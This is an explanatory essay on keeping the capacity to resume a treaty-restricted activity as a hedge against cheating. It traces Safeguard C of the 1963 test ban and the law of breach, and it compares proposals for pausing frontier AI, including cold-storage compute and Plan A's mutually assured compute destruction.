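# Readiness to resume restricted activity as a response to treaty violations

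## Readiness to resume as an answer to cheating

Each party to an arms control treaty gives something up, usually a weapon or a way of developing one, on the understanding that the others will too. A party that doubts the others can comply while maintaining a *readiness hedge*, which is the capacity to restart the restricted activity if another party breaks the treaty. The sites, equipment, materials and people behind the hedge are its *standby capacity*. The classic example is Safeguard C, one of four "safeguards" the United States adopted when it ratified the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. It committed the country to stay able to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere promptly. Proposals to halt the development of the most capable AI systems raise the same choice of whether to keep a hedge, with chips, data centers and research staff in place of test sites and aircraft.

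### Why detection is not enough

Negotiators put much of their effort into verification (the inspections, satellites and instruments that reveal whether a party is complying). Verification alone does not deter cheating, because a government that expects to be caught but expects little to happen afterwards can cheat anyway. In 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked what comes after detection. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, compared Iklé's answers with four decades of experience.

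An injured party can protest and try to turn world opinion against the violator, impose sanctions, use force against the violator's facilities, withdraw from the treaty, or resume the activity that the treaty restricted. Iklé expected little from protest because the public forgets quickly. He thought sanctions would be hard to sustain, since the injured country often has other long-term policies it does not want to risk over one violation. Force may stop the activity directly, but it can start a war. Withdrawal alone changes only a state's legal position, so a country that leaves a test ban without any means of testing has gained very little.

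Resumption differs from other responses to cheating because it targets the advantage the cheat gained. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a study for the research institute RAND, separates military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement from measures that go further. Resumption is the first kind. Suppose a state secretly tests a new warhead and learns something useful. Sanctions make that state poorer but leave it with the knowledge. If the injured party tests too, it can acquire similar knowledge and reduce the cheat's advantage.

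Resumption is limited as a deterrent because a violator that escapes notice comes out ahead, and one that provokes a response in kind only returns to the competition it would have faced with no treaty. Iklé described the cheat's view of the bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even", as Roberts recounts, and concluded that the injured side must also be willing to spend more on defense and risk a sharper arms race. A violator that is caught can do better than even, because it keeps whatever lead it builds up before the other side's restart takes effect.

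Governments still respond to alleged cheating by threatening to resume restricted activity. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, US officials allege that China conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

### What the 1963 treaty banned

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on August 5, 1963, and it entered into force on October 10. Article I, as published in the UK government's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and under Water* (1964), requires each party to prohibit, prevent and refrain from any nuclear explosion in those three environments. It also bans explosions anywhere else that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible, and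 it forbids parties to help anyone else carry out a banned explosion. Underground tests remained legal if their debris stayed within those borders.

Negotiators had sought a ban on all tests since 1958, but they left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, and Soviet leaders regarded the inspectors as spies. Excluding underground tests removed the need for inspectors. It also made underground testing routine for the superpowers, as Burr and Montford observe in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003).

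Americans worried about a one-sided restart because one had recently happened. Both superpowers had suspended testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961, and carried out 31 tests in about three months, according to the JFK Library. The United States was testing underground again by mid-September, but it did not test in the atmosphere again until April 25, 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet restart, partly because President Kennedy wanted to try diplomacy first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, supported the 1963 treaty only on conditions about further testing and better monitoring. The Senate approved it in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19.

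### The law of breach and withdrawal

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty does not forbid a state to prepare for nuclear tests. Its central duty is not to carry out an explosion, so a state can train crews, maintain a test site or store instruments without breaching it. The basic obligation in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which extends the ban to underground tests, likewise covers explosions and not preparations. Drafters of other treaties could ban preparations too, so whether readiness is allowed depends on the treaty.

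Another party's cheating does not automatically release a state from the treaty, so resuming atmospheric tests would still violate it. To resume lawfully, the injured state must first withdraw from the treaty or suspend it on the ground of breach.

Withdrawal is the simpler option. Under Article IV of the 1963 treaty, a party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give all the other parties three months' notice. The withdrawing state alone makes this decision, and it does not have to prove a violation.

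Suspension for breach comes from general treaty law, which states codified in 1969 in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Article 60 deals with a *material breach*: either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If a treaty has two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to terminate the treaty or to suspend all or part of it. With more parties the rules are tighter:

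- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either toward the violator alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position of every other party.

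Suspending a test ban toward the violator alone is nearly useless, because any atmospheric test would still break the testing state's promise to the remaining parties. Getting unanimous agreement is slow and easy to block. The rule about radically changed positions does fit, and lawyers commonly use disarmament treaties to illustrate it. A pause on AI development would probably fall under it too, since one party's secret progress could alter the security of all the others.

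Under Article 65, a state must notify the other parties of what it proposes and why, then wait at least three months "except in cases of special urgency". If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. On paper, suspension is therefore no faster than withdrawal unless the injured state can make a case for urgency. Suspension leaves the treaty in place, however, and the parties must meanwhile avoid acts that would obstruct its return to operation. Under Article 45, a state loses its right to invoke a breach if it learns of the facts and then, by its conduct, acquiesces in the treaty's continuation. A government that protests mildly and carries on as before may therefore weaken its own legal position.

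These articles do not directly govern the 1963 treaty, because under Article 4 the Vienna Convention covers only treaties that states conclude after the convention has entered into force for them. Rules that exist independently of the convention still apply, and the International Court of Justice has described a right to terminate a treaty for breach as a general principle of law, with an exception for humanitarian treaties. A new AI treaty would come under the convention, at least among states that have joined it.

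### Standby programs, leftover capacity and secret head starts

Arguments about readiness often run together three things that look alike from outside.

In a deliberate standby program, a government pays to maintain the capacity to restart a restricted activity. Such a program has a budget line and a stated purpose, and Safeguard C created one.

Leftover capacity is a by-product of work that the treaty permits. After 1963 the American weapons laboratories went on testing underground, which kept experienced staff employed whether or not anyone planned to resume atmospheric tests. Civilian industry can have the same effect. Roberts points to the substantial latent capabilities in states' civilian infrastructure in the chemical, biological and conventional fields. *Latency* is the general term for the ability to build a weapon or system that one does not now have. Leftover capacity can persist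 or fade without anyone deciding that it should.

A secret head start is preparation or banned work that a state hides because it intends to cheat. Its purpose is *breakout*, which means exceeding a treaty's limits, secretly or openly, to gain a lead before others can respond. The equipment may be identical to that of an honest standby program, so it is hard to infer the owner's intentions from it.

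### Proposals to pause frontier AI

*Compute* means the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. *Frontier AI* means the most capable models at a given time. Training them takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, so proposals to limit AI tend to start with compute, which inspectors can find and count. A *pause* is an agreed halt to making frontier AI more capable, during which people may keep using existing models.

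As of December 2026, no treaty limits frontier AI, though drafts and preparatory proposals exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most detailed. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to prevent the creation of AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues fear that such AI could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban new training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, somewhat fewer than some near-frontier models of 2025 required. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster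 of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which were together worth about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which would let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The draft agreement would leave a lot of computing capacity in place. Monitored data centers would keep running existing models, and a state that broke the agreement might use those chips to move quickly. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Yet the draft gives an injured party no right to resume restricted activity. Its listed responses to a violation are extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities. A state that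 wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Under these terms, a state that stayed ready to resume as a hedge against cheating could not lawfully act on that readiness.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a much easier exit. The agreement would run for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing it, and a party could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice. The notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data center to date. If a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data center, Finke wants members to be free to act before it finishes. This provision guards more against outsiders than against cheating members, but it requires much the same capacity.

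Other proposals ask for much less than a treaty. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do AI research. IFP, an American think tank, responded with a list of preparatory steps, including researching verification technology and using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have publicly suggested that they would support managing the pace.

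A new round of atmospheric tests would have brought back fallout and a faster arms race, while restarting frontier AI development would bring back the danger that led the parties to pause. Scher and colleagues anticipate that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. How attractive a government finds a hedge depends heavily on which of those outcomes it fears more.

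### Three positions, four questions

Supporters of national readiness want each state to keep its own standby capacity and decide for itself when to use it, as the United States did with Safeguard C. Others want the agreement to govern the capacity, with the parties declaring it, inspecting it and settling in advance what would allow its use. The AI proposal known as Plan A takes this approach. A third camp would give up the capacity and rely on detection and enforcement instead, because they think the world is safer if nobody can restart quickly than if everybody can.

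These camps disagree partly about values, but mostly about four questions of fact. The first is whether readiness lasts, since a hedge may have to survive years of budgets and retirements without being used. The second is whether the *restart delay*, the time from the decision to resume until the resumed activity has an effect, is short enough to fit inside the *response window*, the time an injured party has before it can no longer answer a breakout. The third is whether governments follow through, since a capacity does not deter a rival who knows that leaders will not use it. The fourth is how the hedge affects stability and trust while everyone is still obeying the treaty, since a rival has to guess whether the standby capacity is meant to answer cheating or to begin it.

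## The case for national readiness

American officials based this case on the events of September 1961, when the Soviet Union ended the informal testing halt with a series of tests it had prepared in secret. President Kennedy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and many senators concluded that the United States should not stop testing again without the means to restart quickly.

### The informal halt and its end

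The halt in nuclear testing was based on announcements. In March 1958 the Soviet government said it would stop testing if the Western powers did too. On August 22 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, which opened in Geneva on October 31. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all carried out last-minute tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union tested twice more on November 1 and 2. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower recalled that his offer applied "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". He considered the United States free of its pledge but continued the suspension for the time being.

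A year later some American politicians wanted to end the moratorium. Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, argued on television that "we cannot afford to fall behind", as Time reported in *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. Eisenhower chose a middle course. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* of December 29, 1959, he said that the moratorium would expire two days later and that the United States considered itself free to resume testing. It promised only to announce any resumption in advance, and meanwhile it would continue weapons research and laboratory experiments. The Soviet government had said during 1959 that it would not test unless the Western powers did so first.

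France, which had not promised to refrain from nuclear testing, began in 1960. Soviet officials warned that further French tests might compel them to resume their own, but neither superpower resumed testing for more than a year. Burr and Montford describe the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories pressing Kennedy to test, and the Soviet military pressing the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet Union resumed first, on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin.

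Counts of the Soviet series vary. In his television address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy spoke of more than 40 tests in two months. Time magazine put the number at about 50, while the JFK Library gives 31. The largest bomb exploded with the force of 58 million tons of TNT. Fourteen of the tests had yields of one million tons or more, which brought the Soviet total in that range to 30. The United States had conducted 20 before the moratorium. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe found that Soviet weapons designers were catching up in many areas and had moved ahead in some.

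The American response came at two very different speeds:

| Date | Event | Days since the Soviet restart |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing | 0 |
| September 5, 1961 | Kennedy authorizes underground tests | 4 |
| Mid-September 1961 | The United States tests underground | about 14 |
| November 2, 1961 | Kennedy announces preparations for atmospheric tests | 62 |
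| March 2, 1962 | Kennedy authorizes an atmospheric series | 182 |
| April 25, 1962 | The United States tests in the atmosphere | 236 |

Underground testing restarted quickly because the weapons laboratories had never stopped working and had added staff during the halt. Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, inferred from the two-week gap that the laboratories must have been preparing for underground tests.

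Atmospheric testing had no such head start. The old Pacific test sites, Eniwetok and Bikini, were too small and too close to inhabited islands, and the British government did not give permission to use Christmas Island until early 1962. Kennedy said in March that the tests would begin once preparations were complete, in late April. Standing readiness could have saved much of the 174 days between the announcement of preparations and the first shot, but it would not by itself have shortened the 62 days before that announcement.

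### Why "violation" is a disputed word

Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet Union had "callously" broken its moratorium while the other side negotiated in good faith. Fulbright, who supported the 1963 treaty, was less critical in a Senate debate that the CIA filed as *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). He described the moratorium as an exchange of intentions, "merely a de facto suspension", with no formal agreement. The United States had declared itself free to resume testing 20 months before the Soviet Union resumed. The Soviet promise depended on restraint by the Western powers, which included France. Fulbright regretted the Soviet decision but thought it "somewhat different from a violation of a treaty".

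Kennedy's complaint is stronger as a charge of bad faith. Soviet diplomats kept negotiating in Geneva while their government prepared a test series, and Khrushchev had said in 1960 that a country that broke the moratorium could expect others to follow. Still, no rule forbade preparation. According to Time, Kennedy wanted a future treaty to provide for inspection against secret test preparations. The treaty he signed in 1963 had no such provision, which benefited Safeguard C, itself a program of test preparation.

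The episode shows how quickly a prepared country can gain an advantage when a halt ends, but it is weaker evidence of how governments behave under a binding treaty. In his July 1963 address, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy contrasted a unilateral moratorium with the new agreement, which he called "a specific and solemn legal obligation." He also wanted the country to stay ready to test. When he postponed underground shots in January 1963 to help the negotiations, he said in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) that the country was keeping the capability to resume at any time and would not accept another indefinite moratorium.

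### How readiness became a condition of the treaty

The Joint Chiefs set out their terms before the negotiators had finished. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they told the secretary of defense that a ban on all but underground tests would be militarily disadvantageous. Soviet scientists could probably carry out some banned tests without anyone noticing or being able to prove it, such as an occasional small explosion high above a remote part of the southern hemisphere. The Chiefs listed six criteria for judging a limited ban, and half of them concerned the American response to a violation:

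- The United States must stay ready to test in the atmosphere, so that it could "react quickly" if the Soviet Union resumed.
- It must be willing to withdraw from the treaty on reasonable evidence of a banned test, without waiting for conclusive proof.
- The procedure for withdrawal must be simple and quick.

They doubted that a president would find withdrawal easy in practice. American experts would first have to agree that a violation had occurred. The government would then need evidence it could show the world, and it would have to prove that the violation was serious enough to justify leaving while friendly and neutral countries urged it to overlook the matter.

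Kennedy feared that the Chiefs would formally oppose the treaty. In a taped conversation on July 9, he told his advisers that if they did, "God we would be in a terrible shape" (John F. Kennedy Presidential Library, *Newly Declassified 1963 Presidential Recording Presents Executive Exchange*, 2007). Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, persuaded them to support it. In his *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27* (1963), he asked the secretary of state what political advantages the treaty offered, so that the Chiefs could weigh them against the military drawbacks. Walter Poole writes in the official Joint Chiefs of Staff history that civilian leaders counted the Chiefs' support for the treaty among Taylor's main achievements. By mid-August the Chiefs unanimously found the treaty compatible with American security, though they still saw "risks and disadvantages" (Democrat and Chronicle,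 *Quick Approval Seen For Test Ban Treaty*, 1963).

Their support came with the four safeguards, which Taylor presented to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on August 15. Jonathan Medalia, an analyst at the research service of the US Congress, reprints the text in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009):

- **Safeguard A** called for "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests to improve American weapons in every area of military significance.
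- **Safeguard B** called for modern nuclear laboratories and research programs that would attract and keep the scientists on whom progress depended.
- **Safeguard C** called for the facilities and resources to "institute promptly nuclear tests in the atmosphere" if such tests became essential to national security, or if the Soviet Union abrogated the treaty or any of its terms.
- **Safeguard D** called for better means of monitoring the treaty, detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

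Safeguard C applied both to Soviet cheating and to a case in which the Soviet Union obeyed the treaty but the United States decided it needed to test anyway. The Chiefs also worried that the treaty would produce "euphoria" and lead Americans to let down their guard.

Some senators remained opposed. John Stennis, whose subcommittee had studied the military effects of a test ban for a year, announced on September 6 that he would vote against the treaty because of its "net military disadvantages". His remarks are in the record the CIA filed as *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications* (1963).

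Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, was easier to win over. He had received perhaps 40,000 letters about the treaty, along with petitions against it bearing 10,000 names. He told the Senate that the same worries kept coming up in the hearings and the mail, including "Are we prepared to resume testing if necessary?" (Congressional Record, 1963). Dirksen drafted a resolution to calm these fears, but dropped it and decided that the assurance had to come from the president. He and Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, met with Kennedy for 45 minutes on September 9.

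Kennedy's reply reached Dirksen by hand the next evening, and Dirksen read it to the Senate the day after. In that reply, the *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), Kennedy gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". They covered all four safeguards in different words and added promises on other subjects, including Cuba and East Germany. He promised "a posture of readiness" to resume the banned tests, and he claimed the right to resume atmospheric testing "forthwith" if the Soviet Union tested in violation of the treaty. Withdrawal required three months' notice, so the United States could have resumed testing immediately only by arguing that a Soviet violation had already released it from the treaty.

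Medalia judges that the assurances in Kennedy's letter were instrumental in winning Dirksen's support, and through it the Senate's. The letter may have mattered less than that, because the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19 on September 24, and 15 supporters would have had to change sides to deny it the 66 votes it needed. Dirksen also gave other reasons for his vote, including his party's 1960 platform and the propaganda victory that rejection would hand to Khrushchev. The Democrat and Chronicle had forecast overwhelming ratification more than three weeks before Kennedy wrote the letter. By then the Chiefs had already endorsed the treaty on conditions, and their endorsement probably won more votes than the letter did. Burr and Montford think the Chiefs' opposition would have doomed the treaty.

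### From readiness to deterrence

The argument for Safeguard C starts from the fact that a country learns about its weapons by testing them. As Kennedy said in his March 1962 address, a nation that refrains from testing "obviously cannot match the gains of a nation conducting tests". A rival that has prepared in secret therefore begins to pull ahead as soon as it resumes testing, and its lead grows until the other side can test too. Kennedy did not think the 1961 series had given the Soviet Union superiority, but Soviet laboratories now had enough data for two or three years of analysis. He worried that if the United States made no progress of its own, a further Soviet series might give Soviet leaders a nuclear force strong enough to encourage aggression.

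Readiness shortens the period in which only the violator is learning from the restricted activity. This reduces what a government can expect to gain from cheating, while the violator still loses the benefits of the treaty and faces the world's anger. Kennedy believed that Soviet leaders would refuse an effective ban as long as they could hope to keep the West from testing "while they prepare in secret", but might prefer a treaty once that hope was gone. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he listed readiness as a further assurance against secret tests, alongside better detection and continued underground testing. Senator Frank Church, a strong supporter of the treaty, agreed that the country must "remain prepared to resume our own testing".

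On this view, a president who can resume testing quickly risks less by promising restraint. Kennedy made such a promise in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes the pledge.

Kennedy himself supplied evidence against part of this reasoning. He told the Senate in August 1963 that all the testing by both countries since 1959 had not substantially changed the strategic balance. If dozens of Soviet tests had not changed it, a few secret ones were unlikely to. But this argument is weakened because the United States had answered the Soviet series with its own, and nobody knows how the balance would have stood if it had not.

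The deterrent effect is harder to establish. Khrushchev expected other countries to follow if one broke the moratorium, and he broke it anyway. Perhaps he was counting on a slow American response, in which case greater readiness might have changed his mind. Or he may have wanted the tests badly enough to accept the competition that followed. Kennedy's argument depends on the first explanation.

The most awkward objection also comes from Kennedy, who rejected the idea eighteen months before he promised the Senate a posture of readiness. In March 1962 he said his government had thoroughly explored joining another moratorium while keeping its test preparations in constant readiness, and had "found it impossible of execution". Top scientists would not go on concentrating on an experiment that might never happen, he said, and large laboratories could not stay alert while they waited for another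 country to break an agreement.

The two positions are compatible because the 1963 treaty still allowed the laboratories to test underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected this testing to keep the laboratories active and retain key people, whereas a complete halt would have left the scientists with only preparations to work on. Safeguard C therefore depended heavily on Safeguards A and B. Even with that support it did not last, and Congress barred further spending on atmospheric readiness in 1993.

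### What the hedge buys, and what it costs

A government can want a hedge even if it does not believe the hedge deters anyone, because skeptics may demand one in exchange for their votes. Medalia explains that debates in the Senate over a treaty's merits change few minds, since each side repeats its case and rebuts the other's, but that bargaining often changes votes. A senator who finds a treaty slightly too risky can support it if the government agrees to measures that reduce the risk, or can demand such measures before voting for it. The package of measures has to satisfy the last senator needed for a two-thirds majority without driving away senators who already support the treaty.

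The later record is mixed. In 1990 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to approve two more treaties limiting nuclear tests, with an updated set of safeguards. In 1999 supporters attached six safeguards to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the Senate rejected it, 48 to 51. Many opponents believed that nothing could replace testing as proof that the weapons worked. A hedge against foreign cheating could do little to satisfy them, because they mainly objected to the United States giving up its own tests.

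One objection is that the safeguards' burdens outweighed the protection they gave. Medalia lists the expense of staying ready among the reasons President Ford loosened Safeguard C in 1976, and he expects that some supporters of a test ban would think a treaty not worth having if its safeguards were too demanding. Kennedy told the Senate that even undetected illegal tests could not give another country enough to offset American nuclear forces. If he was right, Safeguard C protected the country against a fairly small loss.

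The safeguards also worked against one of the treaty's purposes. Church hoped the treaty would slow the development of ever more expensive weapons, after American military spending had grown fivefold in 15 years. Safeguard A committed the government to an aggressive program of underground testing to improve those weapons. The program succeeded. In 1971 a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, credited underground testing since 1963 with making effective Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles possible.

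Whether the bargain was a good one depends on whether the Senate would have approved the treaty without it. If so, the safeguards achieved little and helped to keep the arms race going. But if the Chiefs would have opposed the treaty and brought it down, the safeguards secured an end to American and Soviet fallout, which was a large gain for public health. Given how much Kennedy feared the Chiefs' opposition, the second possibility deserves more weight, though it justifies the package as a whole and not Safeguard C in particular.

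### The same case applied to AI

A government that joined a pause on frontier AI could make the same argument. It would stop developing more capable models but keep its chips, data centers and research staff ready to restart. If a rival broke the agreement, the government could resume training before the rival's lead grew too large, and a rival that foresaw this would have less reason to cheat. Senators and defense officials who expected another country to cheat might then accept a pause they would otherwise block. In the United States, an AI treaty would again need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

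Much of the hardware would remain available without a special program, because engineers could switch many of the chips that run existing models back to training. A government could also keep *cold-storage compute*, a reserve of AI chips left switched off in case the agreement fails. It would have to preserve the software, training data and trained models that developers would need to resume their work. Any such national reserve would conflict with the exit terms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement.

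Keeping staff ready would be the harder problem, for the reason Kennedy gave in 1962. A pause that stopped all frontier training would resemble the complete halt of 1958 more than the treaty of 1963. Researchers could stay in practice by maintaining existing models, studying their safety or training small models below the legal limit. But the closer this work came to frontier development, the more it would undermine the pause. Weapons scientists kept their skills after 1963 by designing better weapons. If AI researchers kept theirs by finding better training methods, they would make the next generation of models easier to build, for their own government and perhaps for others.

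Soviet scientists needed years to turn the data from their 1961 nuclear tests into weapons, which gave the United States time to catch up. A lead in AI could grow faster if developers used each new model to help build the next, so the value of a hedge depends on how quickly a paused program could restart.

The bargain over votes could also fail in a way it did not in 1963. Church and Fulbright could accept readiness to test because a few more atmospheric explosions, though harmful, would not have been catastrophic in themselves. But for supporters of an AI pause who fear human extinction, a government that stays permanently ready to restart preserves the danger the pause was supposed to remove. Enough readiness to win over the skeptics might therefore drive away the agreement's strongest supporters.

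## The case for a reserve held under the agreement

A government that improves its readiness also becomes more dangerous to its rivals. Suppose two disarmed countries would each need six months to rebuild a weapon, and either could work in secret for two months before the other noticed and started too. A country that cheated would then be the only one armed for two months. If one country cuts its rebuilding time to four months, it can rearm as soon as a rival that cheats. But if it cheats, it will be the only one armed for four months. The rival cannot be sure what the faster country intends, so it has good reason to cut its rebuilding time too.

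Supporters of a common reserve want the treaty itself to set how much standby capacity each party may keep.

### Deterrence in a disarmed world

The argument goes back to the early 1960s, when governments were discussing the abolition of all major weapons. In a 1962 article, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a disarmed world would still depend on deterrence, although many supporters of disarmament expected otherwise. He reasoned that people would remember how to make weapons and industrial countries could build them again. A war that began with rifles could become a nuclear war if it lasted long enough. An aggressor would therefore have to consider its victim's ability to rearm.

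The safety of such a world depends on how much advantage a head start gives. If the first country to rearm could bomb its rival's factories and dictate terms, both would want to start at the first sign of trouble, even if each only wanted to avoid coming second. Both could safely wait if the slower country could still rebuild and retaliate, because starting first would then gain little. In the example above, a two-month lead is decisive only if the leading country can use it to stop the other from finishing.

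By this standard, a treaty that removes nearly all the means of rearming can be less safe than one that leaves more in place. A country with only one weapons plant left could lose it in a single attack, so it would be easier to disarm than a country with several scattered plants. The remaining capacity therefore has to be hard to destroy, and the parties have to divide it so that none can outright win a race to rearm.

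### Virtual arsenals

In *The Abolition* (1984), the American journalist Jonathan Schell used similar reasoning to propose abolishing nuclear weapons under an arrangement he called "weaponless deterrence". Countries would destroy their nuclear weapons, but the treaty would let them stay in a defined state of readiness to make new ones, so that "factory would deter factory". The treaty would also allow defenses against nuclear attack, so a country that hid a few bombs could not count on getting them through. It would need many more, and building them would give the other parties more time to notice.

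In his 1995 article *Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*, the American defense analyst Michael Mazarr proposed that nuclear powers take their warheads apart and store the components under monitoring, away from the missiles and aircraft. This *virtual arsenal* would deter attack through the ability to rebuild weapons. With no assembled weapons, nobody could launch one by accident or in a moment of panic. A country that discovered cheating could also respond sooner, because putting stored parts together would take much less time than starting from raw materials.

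The main objection is that a crisis would set off a race to rebuild. Schelling himself raised it in 2009, in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* He described "a nervous world" in which a dozen countries had plans to rebuild at a moment's notice and lists of one another's nuclear facilities to attack. He argued that any serious crisis would become a nuclear crisis, because the first country to get a few weapons could coerce or disarm the rest.

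Dispersed stores and good defenses reduce this danger but don't remove it. A country with missiles on submarines gains little by readying a few more during a crisis, because its rival's submarines can already hit back, whereas a country with parts in a warehouse gains a lot by assembling them before its rival does. Virtual arsenals make a hasty launch less likely but a hasty rebuilding more likely. No nuclear power has adopted one, so the size of each effect is a matter of judgment.

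### Plan A's shared controls

The most detailed AI version of this approach is Plan A, which the American research group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen is listed as lead author, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group. According to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt something like Plan A. Even if they do, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent.

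Plan A begins with the United States and China taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text. This is feasible because only a few companies design the chips and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors would check that the factories shipped only to licensed buyers. Officials would trace existing chips through the manufacturers' sales records, and most of these chips are in data centers too large to hide. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips.

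All of these chips would go to licensed data centers that both sides could audit. Engineers would need one or two years to finish the monitoring equipment. The first installations would cost less than $10 billion, according to 80,000 Hours, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center.

The plan assumes that each government hides the missing 1.5 percent and trains dangerous AI on it. The project calculates that such a program would need more than ten years to reach an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems doing AI research improve AI very quickly. Alexander concludes that the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. He also expects any agreement to collapse eventually, and points to New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. That expectation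 explains much of the rest of the design.

Companies would keep developing AI under a shared limit on capability, which both governments would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and spend years making AI safe. Developers would have to publish the research they do in frontier training centers, but customers' conversations would stay private.

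This arrangement avoids the staffing problem that Kennedy described in 1962, because AI researchers would have real work while the agreement lasted. Publication would also spread their results, so no government could fall far behind in know-how while it complied. If the agreement ended, every party could resume from roughly the same level of knowledge.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A lets the world keep building data centers because Kokotajlo does not want to shrink the economy. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson objects that the added compute, his "dry tinder," would make a later race much faster. He estimates that total compute will grow about 100-fold by the start of 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that was a year away from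 superintelligence in 2029 and might be only a month away with the chips of 2033.

The authors' answer is *mutually assured compute destruction*, an arrangement in which each side can disable or destroy the other's AI data centers if the agreement is broken. It would apply to data centers built after the deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the aim is to return everyone roughly to where they stood before they signed. He recommends two methods, preferably together:

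- **Kill switches.** American chips would need regular coded messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. A government that stopped sending the codes would shut down its rival's chips without hurting anyone.
- **Foreign sites.** The United States would build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck the chips first to keep them from the enemy.

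The second method guards against a hidden flaw in the first and keeps the fighting away from home territory. Chinese missiles aimed at data centers outside Washington could start a world war, whereas a strike on buildings in Mongolia might not. Chip factories and robots would need similar treatment, because a country that kept them could quickly replace what it lost. Forethought reports that Plan A confines both to special economic zones that the rival could easily destroy.

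Each country would keep some chips in cold storage, safe from this threat of destruction, as its stake in whatever followed a collapse. These chips are the closest thing in Plan A to the rebuilding capacity that Schell wanted a treaty to allow.

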